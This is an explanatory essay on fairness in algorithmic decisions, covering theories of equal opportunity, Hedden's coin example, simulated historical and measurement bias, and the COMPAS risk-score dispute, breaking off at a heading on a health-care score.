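Luck egalitarians object to inequalities that come from brute luck and accept those that come from people's choices. The economist John Roemer's version deals with a problem in the formula, which is that circumstances also affect effort. Roemer therefore compares people by their rank π within their own group:

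F^φ(u | c, π) = F^φ(u | c′, π) for all c, c′ and π.

Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference with four job applicants, treating years of education as effort and gender as circumstance. Alice and Bob have five years each, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Under the Rawlsian rule, Alice and Bob should have equal prospects. Under Roemer's rule, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education among the applicants of their gender. Bob may therefore end up with a worse job than Alice under this rule, despite having the same education.

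| Theory | Differences that may count | Differences it treats as objectionable | Measure linked to it by Heidari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal equality | Relevant qualifications, however acquired | Direct use of race, gender and the like | Blinding |
| Rawls's fair equality | Talent and the willingness to use it | Effects of social background, race or sex | Equal error rates or demographic parity |
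| Roemer's luck egalitarianism | Effort, judged by rank within the group | Effects of circumstances, including their effect on effort | Predictive parity |

The links in the last column depend on further assumptions. Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as a − m, where a is what the person actually gets and m is what they ought to get, given what they are accountable for. (They write d instead of m.) Suppose a is the decision D and m is the true outcome Y. Among people with the same Y, the advantage D − Y varies only with the decision, so it has the same distribution in both groups exactly when their error rates match. If everyone ought to get the same, m is constant, and the same reasoning leads to demographic parity. Heidari and colleagues reach predictive parity by treating the prediction as what a person ought to get and the outcome as what they actually get.

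These assumptions are often doubtful. Equal error rates are Rawlsian only if Y does not depend on upbringing, but bad schooling accounted for half of the gap at the college. The link between Roemer and predictive parity is weaker still. If Roemer's rule applies directly to the college's places, applicants with the same rank within their own groups must have the same chance of admission. Each group has the same share of its members at every rank, so the groups' overall admission rates must be equal. Roemer's theory then supports demographic parity at least as well as predictive parity, and implies that the college should offer 40 places to each group.

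Heidari and colleagues deliberately leave it to experts and the people affected to decide which features belong under c and which under e. Binns shows how hard that decision can be. Some reoffending risk scores use the crime rate in a person's family or neighbourhood, which luck egalitarians would normally reject because people don't choose it. But a person may choose to stay in a dangerous neighbourhood to help it, and it seems wrong to penalise that choice. The right theory may also vary with what is at stake. Most people accept tests for jobs but reject tests for voting, even though everyone could have an equal chance to take either.

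Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions treat bias as a deviation from maximum profit, and so build in the interests of the decision-maker, such as a bank or employer. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare. A bank that lends to everyone likely to be a profitable customer might count as unbiased under the profit standard while widening the wealth gap between two groups.

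### Hedden's coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden asks whether fairness requires any of the usual criteria, and looks for a perfectly fair system that violates them. Several of these criteria cannot all be met when base rates differ between groups, so some writers conclude that every system must be unfair in some way. Corbett-Davies and Goel had already suggested in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that the conflict is mainly between flawed criteria.

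In the example, each person receives a random coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, then goes to room A or room B at random. The predictor uses the labeled chance as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labeled chances.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75 and 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6 and 10 at 0.4 |
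| Share that land heads | 50% | 50% |
| Share with a prediction of heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |

Demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity all fail, even though the base rates are equal. Yet the predictor treats nobody unfairly because of their room. It makes more mistakes in room B only because more of the coins there have close to even odds. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, only calibration cannot fail in this set-up. The case also counts against treating Yeom and Tschantz's test for amplified disparity as proof of unfairness, since the predictions differ by 10 points between the rooms and the outcomes do not differ.

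Hedden accepts that an algorithm's failure to meet a criterion may still be evidence of unfairness, and that people can make unjust decisions with fair predictions. When that happens, Hedden would often prefer to change something other than the algorithm, just as a city might keep a congestion charge and lower taxes for poor workers. Hedden grants that this may be politically impossible, and that changing the algorithm may then be the best option.

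Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the coin example involves an unusual kind of probability. Tossing a coin many times reveals its chance of heads, but a defendant's chance of reoffending has to come from data about other people. They think it is wrong, other things being equal, to judge people by what others did, as when an insurer charges a careful driver more because drivers of the same age have accidents. Such a practice needs a justification, and equal error rates might be part of it.

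This reply shows at most that a criterion could be necessary for predictions about people. Hedden's second version of the example also seems to answer it. In this version, loan applicants are randomly assigned to two rooms, and the criteria can again fail for any perfectly calibrated predictor of defaults, including one trained on other borrowers. An applicant may object to being judged by other people's conduct, but that objection would be the same in either room.

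A better reply to Hedden is that his example of the rooms leaves out history. The entry *Algorithmic Fairness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lazar and Stone's argument that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. They think the case is stronger when past injustice caused the difference. Suppose exclusion from banks has left one group with such thin credit records that nearly all its members look like borderline cases, as the people in room B do. The higher error rate for this group then gives its members a reasonable complaint. Hedden could answer that the injustice lies in society and not in the predictor, but a lender able to collect better records would still have a reason to do so.

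Calibration also has critics. According to the encyclopedia entry, Hu argues that it cannot guarantee that a score means the same for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker criterion, Spanning, which keeps some of calibration's properties and is compatible with equal error rates even in nontrivial cases.

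Hedden's example assumes answers to everything that people dispute about the college. The labels are accurate, so WYSIWYG is true, and everyone agrees that the chance of heads is the right thing to predict. Such an example is enough to refute a claim that every fair system must satisfy a given measure, but it cannot show whether a particular gap in admissions is fair.

### The factual and moral parts of a worldview

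A worldview has a factual part, about whether and why groups differ, and a moral part, about which differences may count. Binns's later paper on individual and group fairness traces apparent conflicts between fairness measures to unstated assumptions of both kinds. Everyone at the college could accept that the test is accurate and that the groups differ in present ability, but still disagree about why they differ and what equal opportunity requires.

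| Moral view | If worse schools caused the gap | If applicants' free choices caused the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Formal equality | No bias | No bias |
| Rawls's fair equality | Bias | No bias |

Two people in the left-hand column agree on the facts but disagree morally, so results from a school lottery would not help them resolve their disagreement. The results could help two people in the bottom row, who share a theory of justice but disagree about the facts. In the top row, people with opposite beliefs about the cause reach the same verdict, so people can agree that a system is unbiased without sharing a worldview.

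"We're all equal" can be read as a factual claim or a moral one. Even when the two are separate, each affects how people investigate the other. Binns quotes Lippert-Rasmussen's remark that statistical facts "are often facts about how we choose to act". If racial profiling by the police helps to predict crime, this may be partly because of what the majority does or fails to do, and those choices are open to moral criticism.

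People can also disagree about what defines the groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in which a model for hiring programmers is not given applicants' sex but favours people who studied mathematics. If being steered towards mathematics is part of what it is to be male in that society, the model is using sex. Someone who regards sex and choice of subject as separate facts will say the model is blind to sex.

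### Whether a relative standard is an arbitrary one

Most of these accounts support the view in *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) that bias has meaning only relative to goals or references and is not an intrinsic or universally objective property. This raises the worry that anyone could prove or refute a charge of bias by picking a convenient reference. The invented bank could cite predictive parity, its critics could cite demographic parity, and neither would be wrong.

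Part of the worry is confused. A coin is biased only relative to even odds, but choosing another standard doesn't change how often it lands heads. Once people have named a standard, a charge of bias can be false. For example, the bank's critics would be mistaken if they said that its approved borrowers in group 1 repaid less often than those in group 0.

The standards are harder to defend, but people can argue for and against them. Kelly assumes this when he counts only departures from genuine norms as objectionable biases, though he does not list the genuine norms. Hedden's coin example is an argument about a standard. Hertweck and colleagues' prenatal treatment case is another, since few people who understood it would insist on demographic parity there. People can also demand that a standard be applied consistently. For example, a college that adds points to the score of an applicant who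 was ill on test day should be able to explain why it adds none for years of bad schooling.

Some disagreements will remain. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) concludes that fair inequalities "cannot be objectively determined" because the answer depends on one's theory of justice. That reason alone does not support the conclusion, since one theory may have better arguments than another. But informed people have defended both formal equality and Rawls's alternative for decades, and a developer can't use a data set to choose between them.

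Accusing the other side of bias is unlikely to help. Kelly stresses that people's views about who is biased on a topic depend on their views about the topic itself. Someone who trusts the admissions test will tend to think that a researcher who adjusts its scores is biased, and the researcher will tend to think the same of them. Kelly argues that the person who is unbiased is generally better placed to keep their view. The reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* answers that this person may be more reliable without being more rational, since both people have the same grounds for suspicion. The researcher and the test's defender would do better to agree beforehand on what would count as evidence for the factual part of their dispute, such as the later results of students whom the college admitted without a pass.

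## Simulated data in which the cause of a disparity is known

People can look at the same admissions records and disagree about whether one group's low scores come from bad schools or a bad test. In simulated records, the cause is known because a researcher writes it into the program that generates them. Baumann and colleagues built a generator, Bias on Demand, for such experiments. They gave artificial applicants a disadvantage with a known cause, trained a model on the data, and checked which of the usual remedies worked.

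### How the generator works

Each artificial person belongs to a group A, which is 0 or 1. Each has resources R, such as skill or salary, and a second feature Q, such as the zone of the city where the person lives, numbered from 0 to 3. The program combines these into a hidden score S, and the outcome Y depends on whether the score is above a cut-off c. In simplified notation, with the weights listed for the main experiments,

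R = N_R − h_R·A

S = R − 2Q − h_Y·A + N_S

Y = 1 if S > c, and 0 otherwise.

N_R and N_S are random numbers that make individuals differ. The parameters h_R and h_Y set the strength of historical bias. If h_R is 3, everyone in group 1 actually has 3 fewer units of resources than they would otherwise have had.

Measurement bias changes only the record. The model sees a proxy P_R in place of R, or a proxy P_Y in place of Y:

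P_R = R − m_R·A + noise

P_S = S − m_Y·A + noise

P_Y = 1 if P_S > c, and 0 otherwise.

If m_R is 3, people in group 1 have the same resources as people in group 0, but their recorded resources are 3 units too low. The cut-off c is the average recorded score.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study with its supplement, reports that each data set contains 100,000 people, about half in each group. The model is trained on two thirds of them and tested on the rest. R averages 6 units before any bias is added, and the bias parameters range from 0 to 9. The top of that range is extreme, since a loss of 9 units is more than the average person's resources.

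The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Baumann and colleagues train it once with every variable, including the group, and once with blinding. For the first model, they also set different decision thresholds for the two groups to equalize either selection rates (demographic parity) or true positive rates. This kind of remedy, called post-processing, changes only how the trained model's scores become decisions.

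When the data contain no bias, the model selects 43 per cent of each group and predicts the outcome correctly for 86 per cent of people. Its true positive rate is 82 per cent, its false positive rate is 11 per cent, and 86 per cent of the people it selects have the outcome. These figures are the same for both groups, so the model passes every test.

### Four cases and three remedies

The main experiments cover two settings, each with a disparity that has two possible causes. In college admissions, one group has lower SAT scores. In lending, women have worse repayment records than men. In both settings, Baumann and colleagues assume that the groups would be alike if there were no bias of any kind.

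| Case | No remedy | Blinding | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions: scores reflect real skill, shaped by injustice | Gaps on every measure | No effect | Closes that gap, but accuracy falls | Closes that gap, and accuracy holds |
| Admissions: scores mismeasure equal skill | No added gaps | Creates gaps on every measure | Little to correct | Little to correct |
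| Lending: repayment reflects a real difference | Gaps on every measure | Equalises selection rates | Closes that gap, but accuracy falls | Closes that gap, and accuracy holds |
| Lending: records mismeasure equal creditworthiness | Gaps when judged by the truth | Closes the gaps on every measure | Closes the gaps on every measure | Fails when judged by the truth |

In the first case, blinding does nothing because group 1's disadvantage is already contained in R. Two applicants with the same R and Q have the same chance of success whichever group they come from, so group membership does not help the model predict success. Equalising selection rates reduces accuracy, and the loss grows with the bias, because the college admits some applicants from group 1 in place of better-prepared applicants from group 0. It also widens the gaps in true positive rates and in predictive value. Equalising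 true positive rates does not reduce accuracy and brings the selection rates closer together, but it also widens the gaps in predictive value.

In the second case, the applicants are equally skilled and the test is at fault. Suppose it takes 3 points off every score in group 1. Leaving random noise aside, an applicant from group 1 who scored 5 has a true skill of 8. A model that is given the applicant's group can learn this from past results and treat that 5 like an 8 from group 0. Noise in the scores makes it slightly less accurate but no less fair. A blinded model has to treat every 5 alike, so it estimates a skill between 5 and 8, which is too high for group 0 and too low for group 1. Blinding therefore makes the model less accurate and creates a disparity that the unblinded model did not have.

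In the admissions cases, later results can distinguish historical bias from measurement bias, so Baumann and colleagues are too pessimistic when they conclude that the two look very similar in observable data but call for different remedies. The two biases produce similar scores, but when the test understates a group's skill, its members later do better than their scores predict. The random forest corrects for the faulty test by finding this pattern, and a college could do the same by following up its students. This works only if the later results are themselves a fair measure.

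### Lenient clerks and a biased label

The lending cases remove that condition. In the third case, women actually repay less often, for instance because of lower incomes. The program subtracts h_Y directly from their scores and leaves R and Q unchanged, so men and women have the same mix of features. Blinding then produces equal selection rates, because a model given only R and Q cannot tell the groups apart. In the first admissions case, the injustice acted through a feature available to the model, and blinding was useless. The two cases have much the same moral description, so knowing that a disparity has a historical cause is not enough to predict what blinding will do.

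Baumann and colleagues take their fourth case from Binns's paper on individual and group fairness. In this example, bank clerks are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines. A man who is short of money one month gets extra time and eventually pays, while a woman in the same position is recorded as a defaulter. Men end up with better repayment records although they are no more creditworthy.

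Suppose m_Y is 4, so that every woman's recorded score is 4 too low. Without bias, S averages 3. Women are half the population, so the average recorded score, which sets the cut-off, is 1. A man and a woman who both have a true score of 3 are both creditworthy, since 3 is above 1. The man's recorded score is also 3, and the bank records that he repaid, but the woman's recorded score is −1, and the bank records a default. Leaving noise aside, the bank wrongly records a default for every woman whose true score is between 1 and 5.

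A model trained on these records learns to predict what the clerks will write down. Its estimates for women are correct as predictions of the clerks' records but too low as predictions of creditworthiness, and they fall further below the truth as the bias gets stronger.

Suppose the bank now equalises true positive rates. It can use only the outcomes it has recorded, so it accepts, say, 80 per cent of recorded repayers in each group. These are men with scores above 1 and women with scores above 5. Women with scores above 5 are easy to recognise, so the bank can accept 80 per cent of them while keeping its standard for women high. Women with scores between 1 and 5 count as defaulters, so refusing them does not lower the measured rate, and the model passes the test even though many creditworthy women still don't get a loan.

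Baumann and colleagues call this the biased label problem. It also affects false positive rates and predictive parity, since both depend on the recorded outcome. Anyone who checks the model against the bank's files will find it fair and accurate, even though it is neither. Researchers can see the failure only in a simulation, which also records the true outcome.

Only the two remedies that do not compare the groups by their recorded outcomes succeed. Blinding works because R and Q have the same distribution among men and women, so the model cannot reproduce a shortfall that exists only in the women's records. Demographic parity works because subtracting 4 from every woman's score leaves the women in the same order, so a bank that accepts the top 40 per cent of each group picks the most creditworthy women and the most creditworthy men.

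Neither remedy corrects the records. Among people with true scores between 1 and 5, the men are recorded as having repaid and the women as having defaulted. A blinded model has to average these outcomes, so it gives everyone in that range about a 50 per cent chance of repayment, although all of them are creditworthy. The gap between the groups closes partly because the model now underestimates men too.

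### How far the results depend on the design

Demographic parity succeeds in the fourth case because the bias has a simple form. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this, and their supplement includes a version in which the clerks are stricter with poorly paid women and more lenient with well-paid ones. The program subtracts m_Y from a woman's score if her R is below the median (about 5) and adds m_Y otherwise. Equalizing selection rates is still easy in this version, but it barely changes the other gaps.

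This is because the distortion now changes the women's ranking. In this version Q has a weight of 1, so a woman with R = 4 and Q = 0 has a score of 4, while a woman with R = 6 and Q = 3 has a score of 3. If m_Y is 2, their recorded scores are 2 and 5. A bank that raises its quota for women will therefore select the second woman before the first, although the first is the better risk. Blinding still removes the gaps, because it does not depend on the form of the distortion.

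The good results for blinding in the simulation depend on the fact that neither R nor Q reveals whether a person is a man or a woman. In the hiring case, career breaks and sports clubs revealed the applicants' gender. Most real data sets probably resemble the hiring case more than the simulation, so these results are weak evidence that blinding would work well in practice.

The cut-off for creditworthiness is the average recorded score, so it falls as measurement bias gets stronger. In the example above, it dropped from 3 to 1, so people with scores between 1 and 3 became creditworthy only because the clerks mistreated women. The share of creditworthy people therefore changes with the strength of measurement bias, which makes the loss of accuracy from one strength to the next harder to interpret.

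The supplement also covers missing people and missing variables. Removing members of group 1 at random had no effect on fairness or accuracy, even when only one remained for every hundred members of group 0, until the group became too small to give meaningful results. The generator applies the same rule to both groups, so a model that learns the rule from group 0 can apply it to group 1. The heart-attack model, by contrast, improved when its designer added records of women, because heart attacks do not always look the same in women and men. When the program instead kept only the members of group 1 with the fewest resources, large gaps appeared in selection rates and true positive rates. Leaving R out of the data made the model less accurate but did not by itself create a gap between the groups.

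Historical bias in Q did less harm than historical bias in R, and the harm stopped increasing at a bias strength of about 4. Baumann and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to Q having a lower weight than R, but the listed weights are 2 for Q and 1 for R. A likelier explanation is that Q cannot go above 3. At a strength of 4, nearly everyone in group 1 already has the worst value, so a stronger bias changes little.

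### Two readings of the same repayment records

The bank sees almost the same data in the third and fourth cases, although the underlying facts differ. In the third, a woman would have had a score of 3 in a fairer society, but lower pay has reduced her actual score to −1. In the fourth, her actual score is 3, but the clerks' strictness lowers the recorded score to −1. The bank's file records a default in both cases.

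Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, noticed this when they adapted the generator for their own experiments. In the mathematical model, they observe, historical and measurement bias on the label are equivalent, and the separate parameters only indicate different sources. They merged the two into a single parameter for label bias. (The measured version also contains some extra noise, which a larger N_S in the historical version would match.)

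The equivalence means that the same decisions can be judged in opposite ways. Suppose a blinded model lends to men and women at equal rates. If the records are right, the women it lends to will default more often than the men, and equal rates have made the model less accurate. If the clerks distorted the records, the same loans go to women who are as creditworthy as the men. The researcher decides which case applies by choosing which column to call Y. A real bank has only one column, so it would need other evidence to tell the cases apart, such as how many days of grace its clerks gave to men and to women.

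A similar choice affects the first admissions case. Baumann and colleagues score the model against the results students actually get, so equal selection rates reduce its accuracy. For historical bias in the features, Adriaensen and colleagues instead try to predict the outcomes people would have had in a "normatively desirable world" without discrimination, and score their models against those. By that standard, Baumann and colleagues' equal selection rates would correct an error, since the groups have the same potential and the bias sets every member of group 1 back by the same amount. The reported loss of accuracy from demographic parity therefore matters only to a college that selects on present skill.

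### Writing the assumption into the training

Adriaensen and colleagues' own method makes the user state the assumption. ProbLog is a programming language for rules that hold with a certain probability. One of their examples contains the rule that 10 per cent of people in a poor neighbourhood who could repay a loan suffer a bias that makes the lender refuse them. A neural network estimates the chance h that an applicant could truly repay, and the program converts this into the chance that the records will show a favourable decision:

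P(favourable record) = h·(1 − p) + (1 − h)·q.

p is the chance that a true yes appears in the records as a no, and q is the chance of the opposite error. Both can differ between groups. During training, the program compares this converted figure with the records and adjusts the underlying network. If lenders approved 45 per cent of applicants of a certain type from the poor neighbourhood, an ordinary network would learn 0.45. With p = 0.1 and q = 0, this network would learn 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

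The same 45 per cent would also fit p = 0 and h = 0.45, or p = 0.5 and h = 0.9. Adriaensen and colleagues explain that a program trying to learn p and h together has no unique best answer, and some of the answers are biased models. The value of p therefore has to come from earlier research or from a small sample in which both the true and the biased labels are known. They calculate that about 184 people from the disadvantaged group who truly deserve a yes are enough to estimate p to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

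When Adriaensen and colleagues supplied the correct probabilities, the method came close to the accuracy and fairness of a network trained on unbiased data. It did so even when part of the difference between the groups was real. In such cases, remedies that aim for equal selection rates remove too much of the difference. Yeom and Tschantz proposed their α for mixed cases of this kind. In another test, a true yes was recorded as a no 30 per cent of the time, and Adriaensen and colleagues varied the error rate they gave the program. Accuracy was highest when they gave the correct rate, and small errors in it made little difference.

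Adriaensen and colleagues also tested their method on real school records that included the exam results of 856 students. Other researchers had primed annotators to be biased against boys, then shown them the students' details and asked them to predict who would pass. Adriaensen and colleagues trained models on these predictions and tested them on the exam results. Their method did better than the rival remedies on the F1 score, which combines the share of actual passes a model finds with the share of its predicted passes that are correct. When they scored the models against the annotators' predictions instead, the rivals appeared to do better, which shows that biased labels can mislead a comparison of methods on real data.

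The comparison somewhat favours Adriaensen and colleagues' method, because they used the exam results to estimate how biased the annotators were, and a lender or employer often has no such check. They also assume that the exam results are unbiased, and say that they do not account for any historical bias in them.

### Decisions made one quarter at a time

Real banks also face the problem of selective labels, because refused applicants leave no repayment record. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) uses the Bias on Demand generator because it supplies the missing outcomes. The simulated bank makes decisions in quarterly batches and updates its model with the repayments it observes. The researchers measure fairness against the true outcomes of all applicants, including those refused, even when the bank has learned from mismeasured outcomes.

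They compared an ordinary lending rule with four alternatives. Three of these spend part of the budget on uncertain applicants to learn about them. One picks such applicants at random, one favours those more likely to repay, and one picks only from those whose estimate is too imprecise to place them clearly above or below the threshold. The fourth trains the model on an objective that includes an estimate of what the refused loans would have earned.

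No method was best under every bias. The fourth alternative did well on fairness when the label was biased, but ranked worst when the bank saw a mismeasured proxy for resources. Favouring likely repayers was the most profitable method in nearly every condition. Some results are hard to use. According to the main text, the fourth alternative costs little or no profit, but in the appendix it is consistently the least profitable. Lee and colleagues also describe group 0 as the disadvantaged minority, although the equations they reproduce lower group 1's scores, so it isn't always clear which group gained from a change.

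Lending to applicants it is uncertain about can teach a bank more about people it used to refuse, but it does not correct biased records. If the clerks who record defaults are more lenient with men, each experimental loan to a woman may add another misleading default, because the same clerks record the outcome. The three methods that experiment with uncertain applicants performed much like the ordinary rule as measurement bias on the label increased. Lee and colleagues also identify uncertainty about how much of the existing inequality a decision-maker ought to correct, which they call partly a subjective judgement and leave out of the experiments.

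## Two deployed systems: criminal risk scores and health-care priorities

Outside a simulation, people who study a model usually have only recorded outcomes. Researchers have disagreed since 2016 about whether COMPAS, a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, is biased, partly because nobody has a good record of who reoffends. They have disagreed much less about a score that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, because they could compare it with the patients' medical records.

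### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

COMPAS was a commercial product of Northpointe. Defendants answered a questionnaire, and the software gave each a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

The data came from Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. They checked 400 random cases and found that about 4 per cent of the matches were wrong. To compare errors, they used 7,214 people whom they could follow for two years. They counted a medium or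 high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| Score and outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

In the lending example a positive prediction meant a loan, but here it means a warning, so a false positive harms the defendant. Among people with no new arrest, 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among people with a new arrest, 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score, so both kinds of error disadvantaged Black defendants.

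Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the charge of racial bias. It argued mainly that the scores met predictive parity. Among defendants with a medium or high score in the table, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were arrested again. A judge who saw such a score would therefore have had slightly more reason to expect a new arrest if the defendant was Black.

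The two sides had chosen different measures but were not disputing the counts, since ProPublica had published these percentages itself. Hamilton (2019), a lawyer and criminologist, lists the choice of which error to measure among the "discursive strategies" in the conflict.

### Why equal predictive value led to unequal errors

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sets of figures are connected. Take a group of N people, and call everyone with a medium or high score "flagged". The connection involves four quantities:

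- p is the base rate, the share of the group with a new arrest.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool flagged.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool did not flag.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who had a new arrest. Predictive parity means that PPV is the same in both groups.

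The tool correctly flags (1 − FNR)·p·N people and wrongly flags FPR·(1 − p)·N. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people for every correctly flagged one, so

FPR·(1 − p)·N = (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)·p·N.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)·N gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates (FPR) must differ. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In group 0 the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people have a new arrest and the tool flags 350 of them. For 60 per cent of its flags to be correct, it must also flag about 233 of the 500 people without a new arrest, so FPR is about 0.47. In group 1 the base rate is 0.3. The tool flags 210 of the 300 people with a new arrest and 140 of the other 700, so FPR is 0.20.

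The formula allows an exception for a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, because its PPV is 1 and its FPR is 0 in both groups, whatever their base rates. No risk score for defendants comes close to this.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Their three conditions were calibration within each group, balance for people with the outcome (the same average score in both groups), and balance for people without it. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

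The reason takes only a little algebra. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate, so

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, which is the same as y = p·(1 − x + y).

The last equation must hold for both groups' values of p. If those values differ, 1 − x + y must be 0. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so x must be 1 and y must be 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to judges' estimates as much as to software.

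### What the proofs left open

In Broward County, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest. Because these base rates differed, Northpointe could not have kept predictive parity and also equalised both error rates. That doesn't show that predictive parity was the right measure to keep, or that the gap in error rates had to be so large. Applying the formula to ProPublica's counts shows that the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because the tool also missed a smaller share of Black defendants who had a new arrest than of white defendants who did.

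Chouldechova compared ways to reduce the gap. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, while keeping predictive value equal, would have raised their false negative rate to about 70 per cent. The tool would have missed most of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest. Letting the predictive values differ by a small amount allowed many more combinations of error rates, and Chouldechova thought this might be the better approach in some cases. A court could let them differ by setting a different cut-off for each group, which means giving up blinding.

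The practical importance of the errors depends on what courts do with the scores. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives flagged people the longest permitted sentence, t_max, and everyone else the shortest, t_min. Among people who do not reoffend, the average sentence for Black defendants then exceeds the average for white defendants by

(t_max − t_min) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants).

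With ProPublica's rates and a range of 12 months, the difference is about two and a half months. No court followed this exact policy, but the formula shows why someone could accept that a score predicted equally well for both groups and still object to its errors.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) used the same county's data to argue that fairness constraints on release decisions can greatly reduce public safety. In that argument, as in everything above, the outcome that matters is a new arrest.

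### Whether a new arrest measures reoffending

Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but many crimes never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cited FBI figures showing that police had cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Some of the people whom both ProPublica and Northpointe counted as not reoffending had probably reoffended without being caught. If police catch reoffenders more often in one group than in the other, both sides' figures are misleading.

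Suppose, for example, that 500 people in each of the two groups of 1,000 actually reoffend, and that police catch all of them in group 0 but only 300 in group 1. If the tool flagged half of the 200 they missed, those 100 people would look like false positives in the arrest records, although the tool was right about them.

| Measure | Group 0, by either standard | Group 1, by new arrests | Group 1, by new offences |
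|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% | 89% |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 38% |

Someone who accepts arrests as a measure of reoffending (the WYSIWYG view) will give weight to Northpointe's evidence. On this view, a flag means the same thing in both groups, and the different base rates make some imbalance in the errors unavoidable. Someone who thinks the groups reoffend at equal rates (the WAE view) will look at the right-hand column, where the tool also fails predictive parity, and people in group 0 who do not reoffend are nearly six times as likely to be flagged as those in group 1. The incompatibility proofs can't be used to defend the tool here, because this view takes the base rates to be equal. The correction could also go the other way if police solved fewer of the crimes committed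 in group 0.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending but not as a measure of new arrests. Their best evidence is survey data in which Black people make up an estimated 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users but 29 per cent of drug arrests. They also cite a meta-analysis in which police were consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. They conclude that a fairness constraint might make the tool worse at predicting arrests without making it worse at predicting crime.

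The evidence makes it hard to treat arrests as a neutral record, at least for drug offences, but it does not establish that the groups reoffend at equal rates. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves say that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, without which nobody can tell whether a given constraint would correct too little or too much. They also say that courts are mainly concerned with violent crime, whereas COMPAS predicts any new misdemeanour or felony, so evidence about drug arrests is relevant to only part of the problem.

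Their statistical results are harder to interpret. They estimate that race has an effect of 12 to 19 per cent when other characteristics are equal, but they describe this in one place as a gap in risk scores and in another as a gap in recidivism rates. A gap in recorded recidivism could come from policing, offending or both. They also find that a standard model increases the bias by about 11 percentage points, and infer that COMPAS makes existing bias worse. But they call ProPublica's file the tool's training data, whereas ProPublica describes it as records of people COMPAS had already scored. The result therefore applies to a new model trained on those records and is only indirect evidence about COMPAS.

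Another recent reanalysis, *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), tests whether Black and white defendants with the same risk score differ in how soon they are rearrested. A difference would suggest that something other than the score is involved, but the cause could again be policing, or it could be unequal conditions after release.

Ten years after ProPublica's story, writers still disagree about where the bias lies. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) says the algorithm itself may not be racially biased but reflects racial biases in the justice system and society. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai blame the decision to predict arrests, and think the model adds to the problem. Better arrest data would correct measurement bias, but not any historical bias in reoffending.

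### A health-care score that predicted cost

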